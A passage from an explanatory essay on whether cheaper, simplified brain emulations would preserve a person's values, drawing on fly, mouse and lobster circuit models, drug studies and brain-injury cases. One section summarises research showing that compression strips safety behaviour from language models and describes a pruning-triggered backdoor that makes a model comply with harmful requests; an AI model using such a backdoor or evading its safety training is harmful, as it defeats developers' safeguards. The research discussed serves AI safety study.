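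This is encouraging for neuron simplification, at least for behaviour like feeding. Much of how a fly responds to sugar apparently depends on its wiring, and little on the shapes of its neurons. Values are a harder case, because a person's decency often consists in not doing something. If some of that restraint comes from circuits that are always active, a model whose neurons lack normal resting activity, as the fly model's do, would get it systematically wrong. Adding that activity might fix this fault without adding any compartments, but modellers would first have to know about the fault.

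### The same cortex, modelled twice

The fly study compares a simple model with an animal, but isolating the effect of simplification requires a detailed model and a simple one of the same circuit. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues built both for the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the animal sees. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, inputs and targets. In the detailed version, neurons within 400 micrometres of the centre have compartments, and a ring of simple neurons surrounds them so that the core has no artificial edge. The other version uses point neurons throughout. There are 17 classes of cell and more than 100 distinct neuron models, so even the simpler version is far more varied than the fly model.

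Billeh and colleagues found that the two versions had similar distributions of firing rates in response to visual stimuli. According to *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (2018), an earlier 45,000-neuron model of one layer of the same area still performed satisfactorily on many measures after extreme simplification, but its numerical results agreed less well with experiments.

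Both results concern the early processing of images over short periods, and networks with similar distributions of firing rates can still differ a lot in which neurons fire and when. Billeh and colleagues had also tuned their networks to reproduce recordings from mice. Tuning has since become more powerful. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a model of about 67,000 neurons optimised to match large-scale recordings. If two models are tuned to match the same recordings, it isn't surprising that they resemble each other on those recordings, and they may do so through different mechanisms.

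### One rhythm, many circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how different those ways can be. They studied a small circuit in the lobster's stomach that produces a steady rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts one after another. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to the point where any more would make no difference. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

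To pass, a circuit had to match real lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Each feature had to fall within two standard deviations of the average in 99 animals. Of the 20 million circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. They included every combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took on the full range of strengths. The seventh was weak in nearly every circuit that passed. Even among circuits whose rhythms agreed within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses still ranged from absent to very strong. A newer study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found the same thing in another model of this circuit. Seven of that model's 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, although the rhythms were very similar.

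This result gives some support to pruning. The range of strengths included zero, so most of the synapses are dispensable in at least some circuits. But 98% of the combinations failed, and the ones that worked depended on a balance between their parts. Deleting a synapse from a circuit that relies on it may therefore break that circuit, even if other circuits work without that synapse.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether we can infer how nature builds circuits from a database of models. Later measurements in real animals partly addressed this objection. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that the same property of the same identified neuron differs two- to sixfold between individual crabs. This range is wide, though narrower than the one in the models.

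As with Eon's virtual fly, correct output is weak evidence that a model's internal workings are correct. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even brain recordings often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters unless experimenters also disturb the circuit and observe how it responds.

### Circuits that come apart in the heat

Marder's group used heat to disturb the crab's version of this circuit. Crabs live with changing water temperatures, and warming affects every protein in a neuron, some much more than others. Between 7 and 23°C, the rhythm speeds up but keeps its pattern in nearly every crab. At higher temperatures it becomes irregular and then breaks down, in a different way in each crab, as we would expect if their circuits already differed.

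The breakdown also depends on the animal's history. Marder compares crabs caught in different years. At 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, all of their rhythms looked normal, so testing only at that temperature would have shown no difference between them. At 31°C, the circuits of crabs from 2006 and 2016 had stopped, while those of crabs from 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer, still worked well.

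Models behave in a similar way, except that they lack the crab's evolved tolerance of heat. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) began with models that produce a normal rhythm at 10°C and looked for versions that keep it when warmed. Each model needs 31 values for its conductances, which set how much current its channels and synapses carry, and another 24 for how its parts respond to temperature. Choosing these at random almost never works, and getting the rhythm right at 10°C was not enough, so the modellers had to optimise for heat as well.

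In simulations of a hundred versions of the circuit, random changes to the neurons' own conductances disrupted the rhythm sooner than changes of the same percentage to the synapses. If that held in larger brains, a crude model of the neurons could do more harm than moderate errors in the strengths of their connections. But the circuit has only three neurons, so the result does little to justify deleting half the synapses in a cortex.

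A person's values might fail in the same way if something pushed the emulated brain's activity outside the range on which engineers tuned the model. Heat couldn't do this unless somebody modelled temperature, but terror, grief, exhaustion or sudden power over other people could. Suppose that a developer simplifies an emulation of an honest man and adjusts it until its answers in a month of interviews match those of the precise version. The man's honesty may rest on a balance between, say, fear of being caught, sympathy for the people he would deceive and a habit of telling the truth. The simplified copy could give the same answers with less sympathy and more fear. It would then behave differently from the precise version once it became certain that nobody would catch it lying.

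Marder speculates that people with post-traumatic stress disorder may be close to a similar breakdown, with no visible symptoms until some stress reveals the earlier changes. This is far from evidence about values. A stomach rhythm has one function, and its failure is obvious in a recording, but a copy with altered values might still speak fluently and pursue its aims competently. People also break down under stress, so a copy that never did would be unfaithful too. A developer needs to know whether the simplified copy breaks down under the same conditions as the precise one. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (2013) recommends perturbing an oscillator realistically and to the point of failure. That advice applies fairly well to emulations, although following it would be cruel.

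### What compression does to artificial networks

Engineers have pruned artificial neural networks for decades, and they also quantise them, storing their connection strengths with fewer bits. There is direct evidence of what these networks lose in the process.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues trained many image classifiers, pruned some of them to different degrees by deleting connections, and looked for pictures on which the pruned networks usually gave a different answer from the unpruned ones. Average accuracy hardly changed, even after heavy pruning. But the average hid losses on a small set of pictures, many of them unusual or hard to make out, and on kinds of example that were rare in the training data.

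Language models can also lose safety behaviour unnoticed when they are compressed. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on toxicity, fairness, privacy and ethics, among other things. Models quantised to 4 bits per number scored about as well as the originals, and some did slightly better on ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, scores fell sharply. Pruning did more damage, and scores clearly dropped when half of the connections were removed. Ordinary tests of ability didn't reveal the extra risk. In *Q-resafe* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that common quantisation methods weakened safety behaviour, but a targeted repair could restore much of it with little loss of usefulness.

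Two further studies suggest why a model can lose safety without losing much ability. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* (2024), Wei and colleagues searched Llama 2 chat models for the connections that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general usefulness. These made up about 3% of all connections. Deleting them made the models much less safe but barely less capable.

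Egashira and colleagues built language models that behave well until somebody prunes them (*Fewer Weights, More Problems*, 2025). They trained bad behaviour into connections that standard pruning methods would probably keep, then cancelled it out using connections those methods would probably delete. Pruning removed the cancelling connections, and in the worst cases the model then complied with over 95% of harmful requests.

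The same thing could happen in a human brain that no one has sabotaged, if many weaker connections restrain a strong tendency. Some people's good behaviour may well depend on this kind of restraint, and pruning the weakest connections would then remove it but leave the tendency.

Human values may be harder to remove by pruning than a language model's safety training. Safety training comes late in the making of a language model and changes it relatively little, which may be why so few connections carry so much of the effect. People acquire their values over decades, along with everything else they learn, so those values may be spread more widely through the brain. However, damage to an emulation would be harder to repair and to detect. Developers often retrain an artificial network after pruning it to recover what it lost, but an emulation could only be retrained to match the behaviour of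 a more precise emulation, which somebody would have to pay to run. Engineers also couldn't put a million questions to an emulation in an afternoon, as they can with a compressed language model, if it costs $20,000 an hour and thinks at human speed.

Experiments on brain models would be more informative than any of this, and the first ones would be cheap. Researchers could delete the weakest half of the connections in the fly model, strengthen the rest to compensate, and repeat the 164 predictions to see which fail. They could test neuron simplification in a similar way by comparing the paired models of mouse cortex on stimuli unlike any the modellers used for tuning.

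## Simplifying brain chemistry and learning

The connections in those fly and mouse models never change, so neither experiment would show how a simplified brain develops over months or years. Living brains change constantly, and an emulation needs equations, called update rules, to reproduce this plasticity. Developers could save money by simplifying these rules or leaving them out. They could do the same with neuromodulation by chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave it out.

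### From milliseconds to decades

An electrical impulse lasts about a millisecond, while the brain's physical structure changes over decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the brain's timescales span at least twelve orders of magnitude.

| Timescale | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Equations with decades of experimental support |
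| Under a second to several seconds | Synapses weaken with use and recover | Good working models |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in the strength of synapses | Models that fit laboratory experiments |
| Days to weeks | Synapses appear and disappear | Least understood |

The slow changes are hard to study because researchers would have to watch the same synapses for days inside a working brain. Microscopes that can resolve every synapse need dead tissue, so they can image each synapse only once. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but conditions there are very different from those in a brain. Existing models of long-term learning match what happens when an experimenter stimulates a synapse in a fixed pattern, but nobody knows whether they also hold for the irregular activity of ordinary life.

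Slow changes also involve more of the cell's machinery. Linssen and Koene describe how activity switches genes on and off inside a neuron, which can lead it to form new synapses, eliminate unused ones and alter its energy metabolism. Sleep, stress and hormones also affect learning, but a rule that depends only on spike timing cannot represent them.

Working out the update rules could be expensive. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition describes a hypothetical programme that grows neurons of known types, stimulates them, and then preserves them to read out their chemistry. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. The memo predicts that this would be mostly a one-off cost, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their update rules.

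Freezing the connections by leaving out long-term learning would also make each copy cheaper to run. Without the variables for learning, a synapse needs about 10 bytes at 16-bit precision, so 170 trillion of them need 1.7 petabytes. That fits on about 21,000 H100s instead of 40,000 and cuts the price from $80,000 an hour to roughly $42,000, about the same saving as deleting half the connections.

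Neuromodulation, by contrast, might take very little computation. The chemicals spread through the tissue, so a model could perhaps store one concentration for each cubic millimetre of brain, or 1.2 million numbers per chemical. Finding out which receptors each neuron has and what they do is the expensive part. Expansion microscopy can show four to six kinds of protein at a time, and each further round of staining and imaging adds to the cost of the scan.

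### What the chemistry does

Neuropeptides, the signalling molecules missing from the fly model, are an example of what a wiring diagram leaves out. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, there are hundreds of them, and they can act for a long time because the brain has no specific mechanism to clear them. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides show many behavioural defects. In flies, neuropeptides help regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. In humans, the neuropeptide oxytocin influences how mothers bond with their newborns.

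At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley argued that modellers underrate signals that travel outside synapses. In the worm *C. elegans*, he said, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. This suggests that a connectome is a poor guide to which neurons work together, though it doesn't show that chemicals link the other 99% of pairs, since a third neuron could be driving both. Another speaker, Renaud Jolivet, similarly argued that modellers neglect glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

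A developer could keep each chemical at its average level instead of leaving it out. The emulation would then be in the same chemical state at a funeral as at a party. If a mother's love for her children has come to depend on lasting connections between neurons, a copy of her with constant oxytocin might still love them, but it might not bond with a new baby in the same way.

### A frozen emulation

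The connections in a frozen emulation do not change, so it can react but not learn. It could still recognise a face, understand a question and recall what the person knew on the day of the scan. Its voltages would keep changing and its synapses could still weaken temporarily, so it could follow a train of thought for a while before forgetting it.

The memo's guess is that such a copy would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but no longer. There is little evidence either way. People with severe amnesia can hold sensible conversations for decades, but their brains still adjust in many other ways, whereas a frozen emulation could not adjust at all. The most advanced simulation of a whole worm has frozen connections and moves realistically, but a worm's movements are a poor test of how long a human mind would stay coherent.

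Freezing the copy's connections does have one safety advantage, because it prevents them from drifting. An operator could start the copy from a saved state, ask it a question, record the answer and then reset it. Every answer would come from the same person, so the copy would almost automatically meet the requirement that its values last.

But a frozen emulation would only work for short tasks. It could not get to know a colleague or spend a week on a difficult case. It could not learn from hurting someone, because it would not remember doing it. Written notes would help with facts, as they do for people with amnesia, but reading that you hurt a friend is not the same as having learned from it. Most jobs require learning, so a developer who wants a useful worker will probably add approximate update rules. One speaker at the workshop suggested using a trained AI model to capture the brain's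 plasticity, so that developers would not have to work out the rules themselves.

### Slightly wrong rules as a long course of drugs

According to the memo, an emulation with approximate rules would be coherent but would gradually become a different person. Its reasoning is that the brain's fast workings seem robust, since people can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still think and speak. Learning and emotion seem much more sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and common antidepressants alter emotional responses. Even changing one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble someone on a long course of drugs, recognisably the same person but with a different temperament and different ways of learning.

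The memo also raises the worse possibility that wrong rules could push the copy into states that no biological brain can reach. Linssen and Koene similarly warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders not found in nature. Human drug studies can't provide evidence about such states, because all their subjects have biological brains.

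The comparison with drugs also conflates two kinds of error. If the serotonin level is wrong, the emulation behaves differently immediately, and correcting the level should largely fix the problem. The effects of a wrong update rule appear only later, as errors build up in the connections. Linssen and Koene suggest testing an emulation right after the upload, before new experiences change it. That is a sensible way to catch the first kind of error, but it would miss the second.

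### Dopamine and impulse control

The best evidence that a chemical change can alter what people want comes from Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that produce dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links these drugs to compulsive behaviour through their effect on the mesolimbic pathways, which are important for motivation and reward.

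In 2010 Daniel Weintraub's team published a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. As NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* describes it, the team selected patients at random during scheduled clinic visits and interviewed them about four kinds of compulsive behaviour. A drug manufacturer supported the study. MDedge reported these figures when the team first presented its results at a congress:

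| Current disorder | Patients on dopamine agonists | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The study looked at each patient only once, and patients on agonists may have differed from the rest in other ways. But later studies found much the same. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) examined 470 patients in Luxembourg and found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of those on agonists and 6.9% of the rest. It also followed 156 patients for two years, and the disorders became more common among agonist users over that time. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that the risk rose with the dose.

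Reported rates of impulse control problems in Parkinson's patients vary too much to carry over to emulations. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (2016), Wang, Wei and Xiao found nine cases among 217 patients, or about 4%. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but that figure includes excessive hobbies and overuse of medication.

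About five in six patients on agonists in Weintraub's study had none of the four disorders. In the Spanish study, patients who developed compulsive behaviour were more likely to have had such problems before, or to have an impulsive personality. The drugs may therefore bring out a tendency that some people already have. If so, the same fault in an emulation's dopamine system could be harmless in a copy of one person but cause severe problems in a copy of another.

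Much of the effect seems to be reversible. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still on them. People probably often stop because of these behaviours, so if the effect were permanent, we would expect the behaviours to be more common among those who had stopped. However, all of these patients had a disease that damages the dopamine system, and a healthy brain might cope better with the same drug.

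### Serotonin and harm

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett's team tested moral values more directly by giving healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, and comparing its effects with those of a placebo and another drug. The volunteers judged dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. On citalopram they were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where rejecting an offer costs the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

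*Normal Human Variation*, a contribution to the debate over moral enhancement, warned against reading too much into answers about hypothetical dilemmas. A later experiment used real pain. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues had people make 172 choices between money for themselves and electric shocks for either themselves or a stranger, knowing that one of the choices would be carried out. The team modelled the value of switching from one option to the other as follows, leaving out a term for loss aversion:

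$$\Delta V=(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m-\kappa\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ measures how much the person minds causing harm. At $\kappa=0$ a person would accept any number of shocks for money, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 they would give up more and more money to prevent a single shock.

Among 89 volunteers, one dose of citalopram raised the amount people would pay to prevent a shock to a stranger from 44 to 73 pence, and to prevent one to themselves from 35 to 60 pence. In a separate group of 86, levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed people's usual tendency to spare strangers more than themselves. This effect was weaker, at about ten more shocks for the stranger over the experiment.

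So one pill can substantially change how a person trades money against someone else's pain. But citalopram made people just as reluctant to hurt themselves, so the change was not specifically moral. This fits a hypothesis in the review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to end badly. In *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, a separate team (Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) also found more prosocial behaviour after a dose of citalopram.

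These studies tested people within hours of a single dose, so they mainly measure serotonin's immediate effects. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing a long course of drugs, in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*. They gave 66 healthy volunteers either escitalopram, the active part of citalopram, or a placebo for about 26 days, and found no significant difference in moral judgement or in a similar game about unfair offers. With groups this small, though, a study has a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

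Escitalopram did reduce reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly past rewards guide a person's choices. Volunteers taking it were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. Langley and colleagues suggest that this may explain the emotional "blunting" that many patients describe. Their final questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence that the effects wear off, because the volunteers filled them in only about two days after the last pill and the earlier questionnaires had also shown no difference except in sexual side effects.

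Drugs may also alter learning itself. In *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* (2018), Skandali, Rowe and colleagues found that a single dose of escitalopram made people slower to learn which of two patterns was usually correct. Those on the drug averaged 4.6 errors, compared with 1.8 on placebo. In *Serotonin modulates asymmetric learning from reward and punishment in healthy human volunteers* (2022), Michely, Eldar and colleagues found that people learned more from punishment and less from reward after a week of citalopram. Langley and colleagues advise caution, because the effects of a week of treatment did not differ significantly from those of one dose, and their own longer study found normal learning rates.

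The human evidence therefore supports part of the memo's argument, since people can stay coherent while a drug changes what they want or how much they mind causing harm. But the large effects appeared in patients whose dopamine system was already damaged, or after single doses that wear off. No study has followed a healthy person whose learning was slightly biased in one direction for years, the case that matters most for an emulation.

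### A tenth of a percent a day

A simple calculation shows what such a bias could do. Suppose that a faulty update rule makes a connection stronger than it should be by 0.1% of its correct strength each day, and that the brain's own regulation removes a fraction $r$ of the accumulated deviation each day. If $d_n$ is the deviation after $n$ days and $b$ is the daily error, then

$$d_{n+1}=(1-r)\,d_n+b$$

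Without regulation, $r=0$ and the deviation grows by the same amount every day. After three years it reaches about 110%, so the connection is more than twice as strong as it should be. If regulation removes 1% of the deviation each day, the deviation levels off at $b/r=10\%$, where the amount removed equals the amount added.

| Daily error | Regulation | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
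|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 37% | 110% | 365% |
| 0.1% | Removes 1% of the deviation a day | 9.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01% | None | 3.7% | 11% | 37% |

In the last row, a developer who makes the rule ten times more accurate but drops the regulation gets a larger deviation within three years, and it is still growing. Dropping the regulation may therefore do more harm than a fairly large error in the rule.

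Brains do have this kind of regulation. A neuron that has been too active for hours or days tends to weaken all of its inputs, and one that has been too quiet strengthens them. Simulating this takes little compute, because the model needs to update it once a second at most. A developer might still leave it out, since its mechanisms are poorly understood and a short test wouldn't reveal the omission. After a week, the deviation is 0.68% with regulation and 0.70% without it.

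However, this kind of regulation keeps a neuron's activity steady, which doesn't guarantee that a person's values stay the same. In the lobster's stomach, circuits with very different connections produce nearly the same rhythm, so an emulation's connections could change a good deal while the average activity of its neurons stayed normal. A developer could remove errors by pulling every connection back towards its strength on the day of the scan, but this would also remove what the person had learned since then. If each connection moved 1% of the way back each day, half of anything the person learned would be gone in ten weeks.

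### People who stay themselves

One could reply that people are more stable than this suggests. Their friends still recognise them through illness, decades of medication and old age. Hardly anyone keeps exactly the same values from 30 to 60, so it would be unfair to demand that of an emulation. It should instead be compared with the range of people the original might have become.

This is a good reply to the idea that any chemical inaccuracy would ruin an emulation. It fits the drug studies, in which most people on dopamine agonists had no impulse control disorder and healthy volunteers seemed much the same after a month on an antidepressant. It is less reassuring about values, because a person can remain recognisable while their values change. A man who starts gambling away his family's savings still tells the same jokes and has the same memories, and his wife may not find out for months.

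People also stay stable partly because their regulation still works. A drug acts on a brain that adjusts to it, in a body that evolved to survive illness and ageing, and a doctor can lower the dose if something goes wrong. An emulation without this regulation would not have the same protection. If engineers corrected a faulty update rule after three years, the deviation would halve every ten weeks in an emulation with the regulation in the example, but the altered connections would stay as they were in one without it. The operator could restore the copy saved on the first day, but that would erase three years of the person's memories.

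## Leaving out whole regions, and brain-inspired AI without human drives

The savings described so far all involve keeping some version of every part of the brain. A developer could also leave out whole regions that contribute little to the work customers will pay for. The result would be a partial emulation, which reproduces some of the brain's useful workings but not a whole person. Or the developer could build neuromorphic AI, which uses general principles from the brain without copying any individual. Whether either would have human values depends on where in the brain people's motives come from.

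### A learning system and a steering system

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into what he calls the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of a human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. In his view, these regions produce useless output early in life and become useful by learning. Genes supply their learning rules and rough layout, but not what they learn. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains reactions and drives that evolution built in, and it sends the learning regions rewards and other signals that shape what they learn to pursue.

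The chess program AlphaZero similarly had only one measure of success, the result of the game, and all of its strategy came from learning to win. Squirrels and people may have roughly similar learning systems, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while a person's might reward them for gaining other people's respect. On this view, a human cortex that grew up with a squirrel's rewards would develop very different desires from a person's.

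The Steering Subsystem has to work without understanding the world. A mouse's brainstem has its own crude vision, which can detect a dark shape expanding overhead and make the mouse run, but it has no concept of a bird. Likewise, a person's hypothalamus has no concept of a debt or an apology. The cortex learns those concepts, and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will store them. So if guilt about an unpaid debt draws on a built-in drive, something must connect that drive to the right thoughts, and nobody has worked out how this happens.

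Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes active in them, give the division some support. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to contain the greatest variety of neurons, perhaps 1,000 types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety turned up deeper down, in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and the other learning regions mostly repeat the same few types. If a region has $N$ neurons of $T$ types, the relation is roughly

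$$T\propto N^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. A steering region with twice as many neurons therefore has more than twice as many types. Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning region grows by adding copies of a general-purpose unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network, whereas each built-in behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, in time with the breath.

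They count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the built-in drives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, nausea or what looks like loneliness. In rare reports, people felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

### Why a developer might skip the drives

Leaving out the Steering Subsystem would save almost no computing. By the usual count, about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. That leaves less than a billion, or about 1%, for everything else, including the Steering Subsystem.

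Leaving out the Steering Subsystem could save a great deal of research, however. Byrnes estimates that it has a few thousand distinct cell groups and that neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Even a team that wanted only to copy a brain, without understanding it, would need to measure each type of cell to write its equations. In the cortex, a model of one small piece might work for many others with minor changes. The cortex is also the part employers would want. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as a learning machine that could equally well learn to drive a car or to generate language.

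Byrnes thinks a developer would need to include a few drives to get an intelligent system at all. Without curiosity, it might never explore enough to learn much, and without some innate interest in human speech and faces, it might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. But he sees no need for sympathy, guilt, loyalty, a sense of fairness, hunger or a fear of spiders. A developer could instead reward whatever serves the business, such as a rising bank balance.

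Byrnes's main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can be very capable. They can learn what other people consider honourable and answer questions about it correctly, without caring about it. This shows that people with unusual social drives can be intelligent, but not that intelligence could develop without any social drives, since even sociopaths, as he notes, are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

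The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way but draws a more comforting conclusion. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that a cortex has no goals of its own, so a machine built on the same principles would have no reason to harm anyone. Byrnes replies that no developer would run a cortex by itself, because it wouldn't do anything useful, and that the risk depends on the motivation the developer adds to make it work.

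That applies to a partial emulation of an adult too. Damage to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma, so an emulated cortex would probably need an artificial source of arousal before it did anything, and artificial rewards before it could learn normally. Suppose a developer scans a kind nurse, copies her cortex and rewards the copy for closing cases quickly. At first the copy might comfort patients out of habit, since she has the nurse's memories and knows what kindness is. But relieving patients' pain would no longer be rewarding to her, while hurrying them would be, so we should expect the habit to fade if her connections can change. Freezing the connections would preserve the habit but make her much less useful. Neuromorphic AI that learned from scratch with the same rewards would never have had the habit.

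At least one company is trying to learn from the cortex without copying a particular person's brain. Flourish, a startup founded in 2025, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. The company estimates that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It plans to equip a neuroscience lab with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, the repeating groups of neurons that Byrnes would assign to the Learning Subsystem. The resulting design might be safe, but if compassion comes from the hypothalamus, a design based on cortical columns probably wouldn't reproduce it.

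### Doubts about the division

Byrnes's account is a hypothesis, and in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he says he isn't sure whether it is mainstream. Chen and Macosko's paper is only partly independent support, because they credit him with inspiring the idea. The atlases are independent, but they map cell types and don't show where values come from. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and digestion, which might account for much of the variety of cell types there.

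Some neuroscientists doubt that the cortex learns from scratch. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been shut since birth, which suggests that genes build in some of the wiring. But waves of activity sweep across the retina before an animal first sees, and blocking them disrupts the cortex's development, so the cortex may be learning from those waves. The starting state is also hard to separate from learning, because neurons already signal to each other while they are still migrating and forming connections.

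This dispute matters more for neuromorphic AI than for emulation. If genes build a lot into the cortex, a developer who copied only its learning rule would get a less capable system than Byrnes expects. Someone who scans an adult's cortex gets the finished wiring, whether it came from genes or learning.

For an emulation, the bigger worry is that an adult's values don't belong wholly to either the Steering Subsystem or the parts of the brain that learn. Byrnes himself holds that a goal such as getting out of debt comes from innate drives and learned ideas together. The drives also change during life. Puberty, body fat and an animal's rank shift the balance between them, so even a careful copy of the Steering Subsystem would be incomplete if it kept every drive at its strength on the day of the scan. If values depend on both parts, damage to the cortex alone should be able to change them.

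### Injuries that change values but spare intelligence

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and above the eyes, is part of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied six people who had lost this area on both sides of the brain as adults. They had normal general intelligence and still knew the usual moral rules, but felt little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The researchers compared their answers to 50 hypothetical scenarios with those of 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with no brain damage.

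The three groups gave similar answers to most of the scenarios, including those where the harmful act was plainly selfish. But the six patients were more willing to approve of someone doing something horrible with their own hands to prevent a greater loss, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. Six patients is a small sample, and they were judging stories rather than real situations. The result shows that losing a small area of the brain can change someone's moral judgement without lowering their intelligence. It doesn't show that their values got worse, and many philosophers would say the patients were right.

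The evidence for worse values comes from people with much earlier injuries. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1999) describes a woman of 20 who was run over at 15 months and a man of 23 who had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with normal siblings, and both scored normally on intelligence tests. Yet both lied and stole, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. They also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, tending to justify decisions by whether they would be punished. People who suffer such damage as adults can usually still reason about right and wrong, even if they behave badly.

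With only two patients, this could be partly coincidence, or due to something else about their injuries. But it fits the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps people learn moral behaviour as well as carry it out. It also complicates the simplest reading of Byrnes's division, that a developer could keep human values by copying the hypothalamus and brainstem. Brain scans showed damage only in the patients' prefrontal area. If their built-in social drives were intact, those drives weren't enough for them to develop normal moral behaviour.

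Dementia research offers larger samples. Liljegren, Naasan, Temlett and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for crimes that began during the illness. Their broad definition of crime included theft, trespassing, unwanted sexual advances and traffic offences, whether or not anyone pressed charges.

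| Diagnosis | Patients | With new criminal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia | 171 | 64 (37.4%) |
| Semantic variant primary progressive aphasia | 89 | 24 (27.0%) |
| Huntington's disease | 30 | 6 (20.0%) |

Alzheimer's disease typically impairs memory first. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and often changes personality while memory is still fairly good. Criminal behaviour was among the first signs of illness in 14% of patients with the behavioural variant, compared with 2% of those with Alzheimer's.

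The comparison is biased because doctors diagnose the behavioural variant partly from a loss of inhibition and empathy, so patients who break social rules are more likely to get that diagnosis. Their families and doctors may also be more likely to record such incidents. And frontotemporal dementia eventually damages planning and language too, so the injury studies are stronger evidence that values can change while intelligence stays the same. Even so, the patients with the most obvious memory problems were not the most likely to steal.

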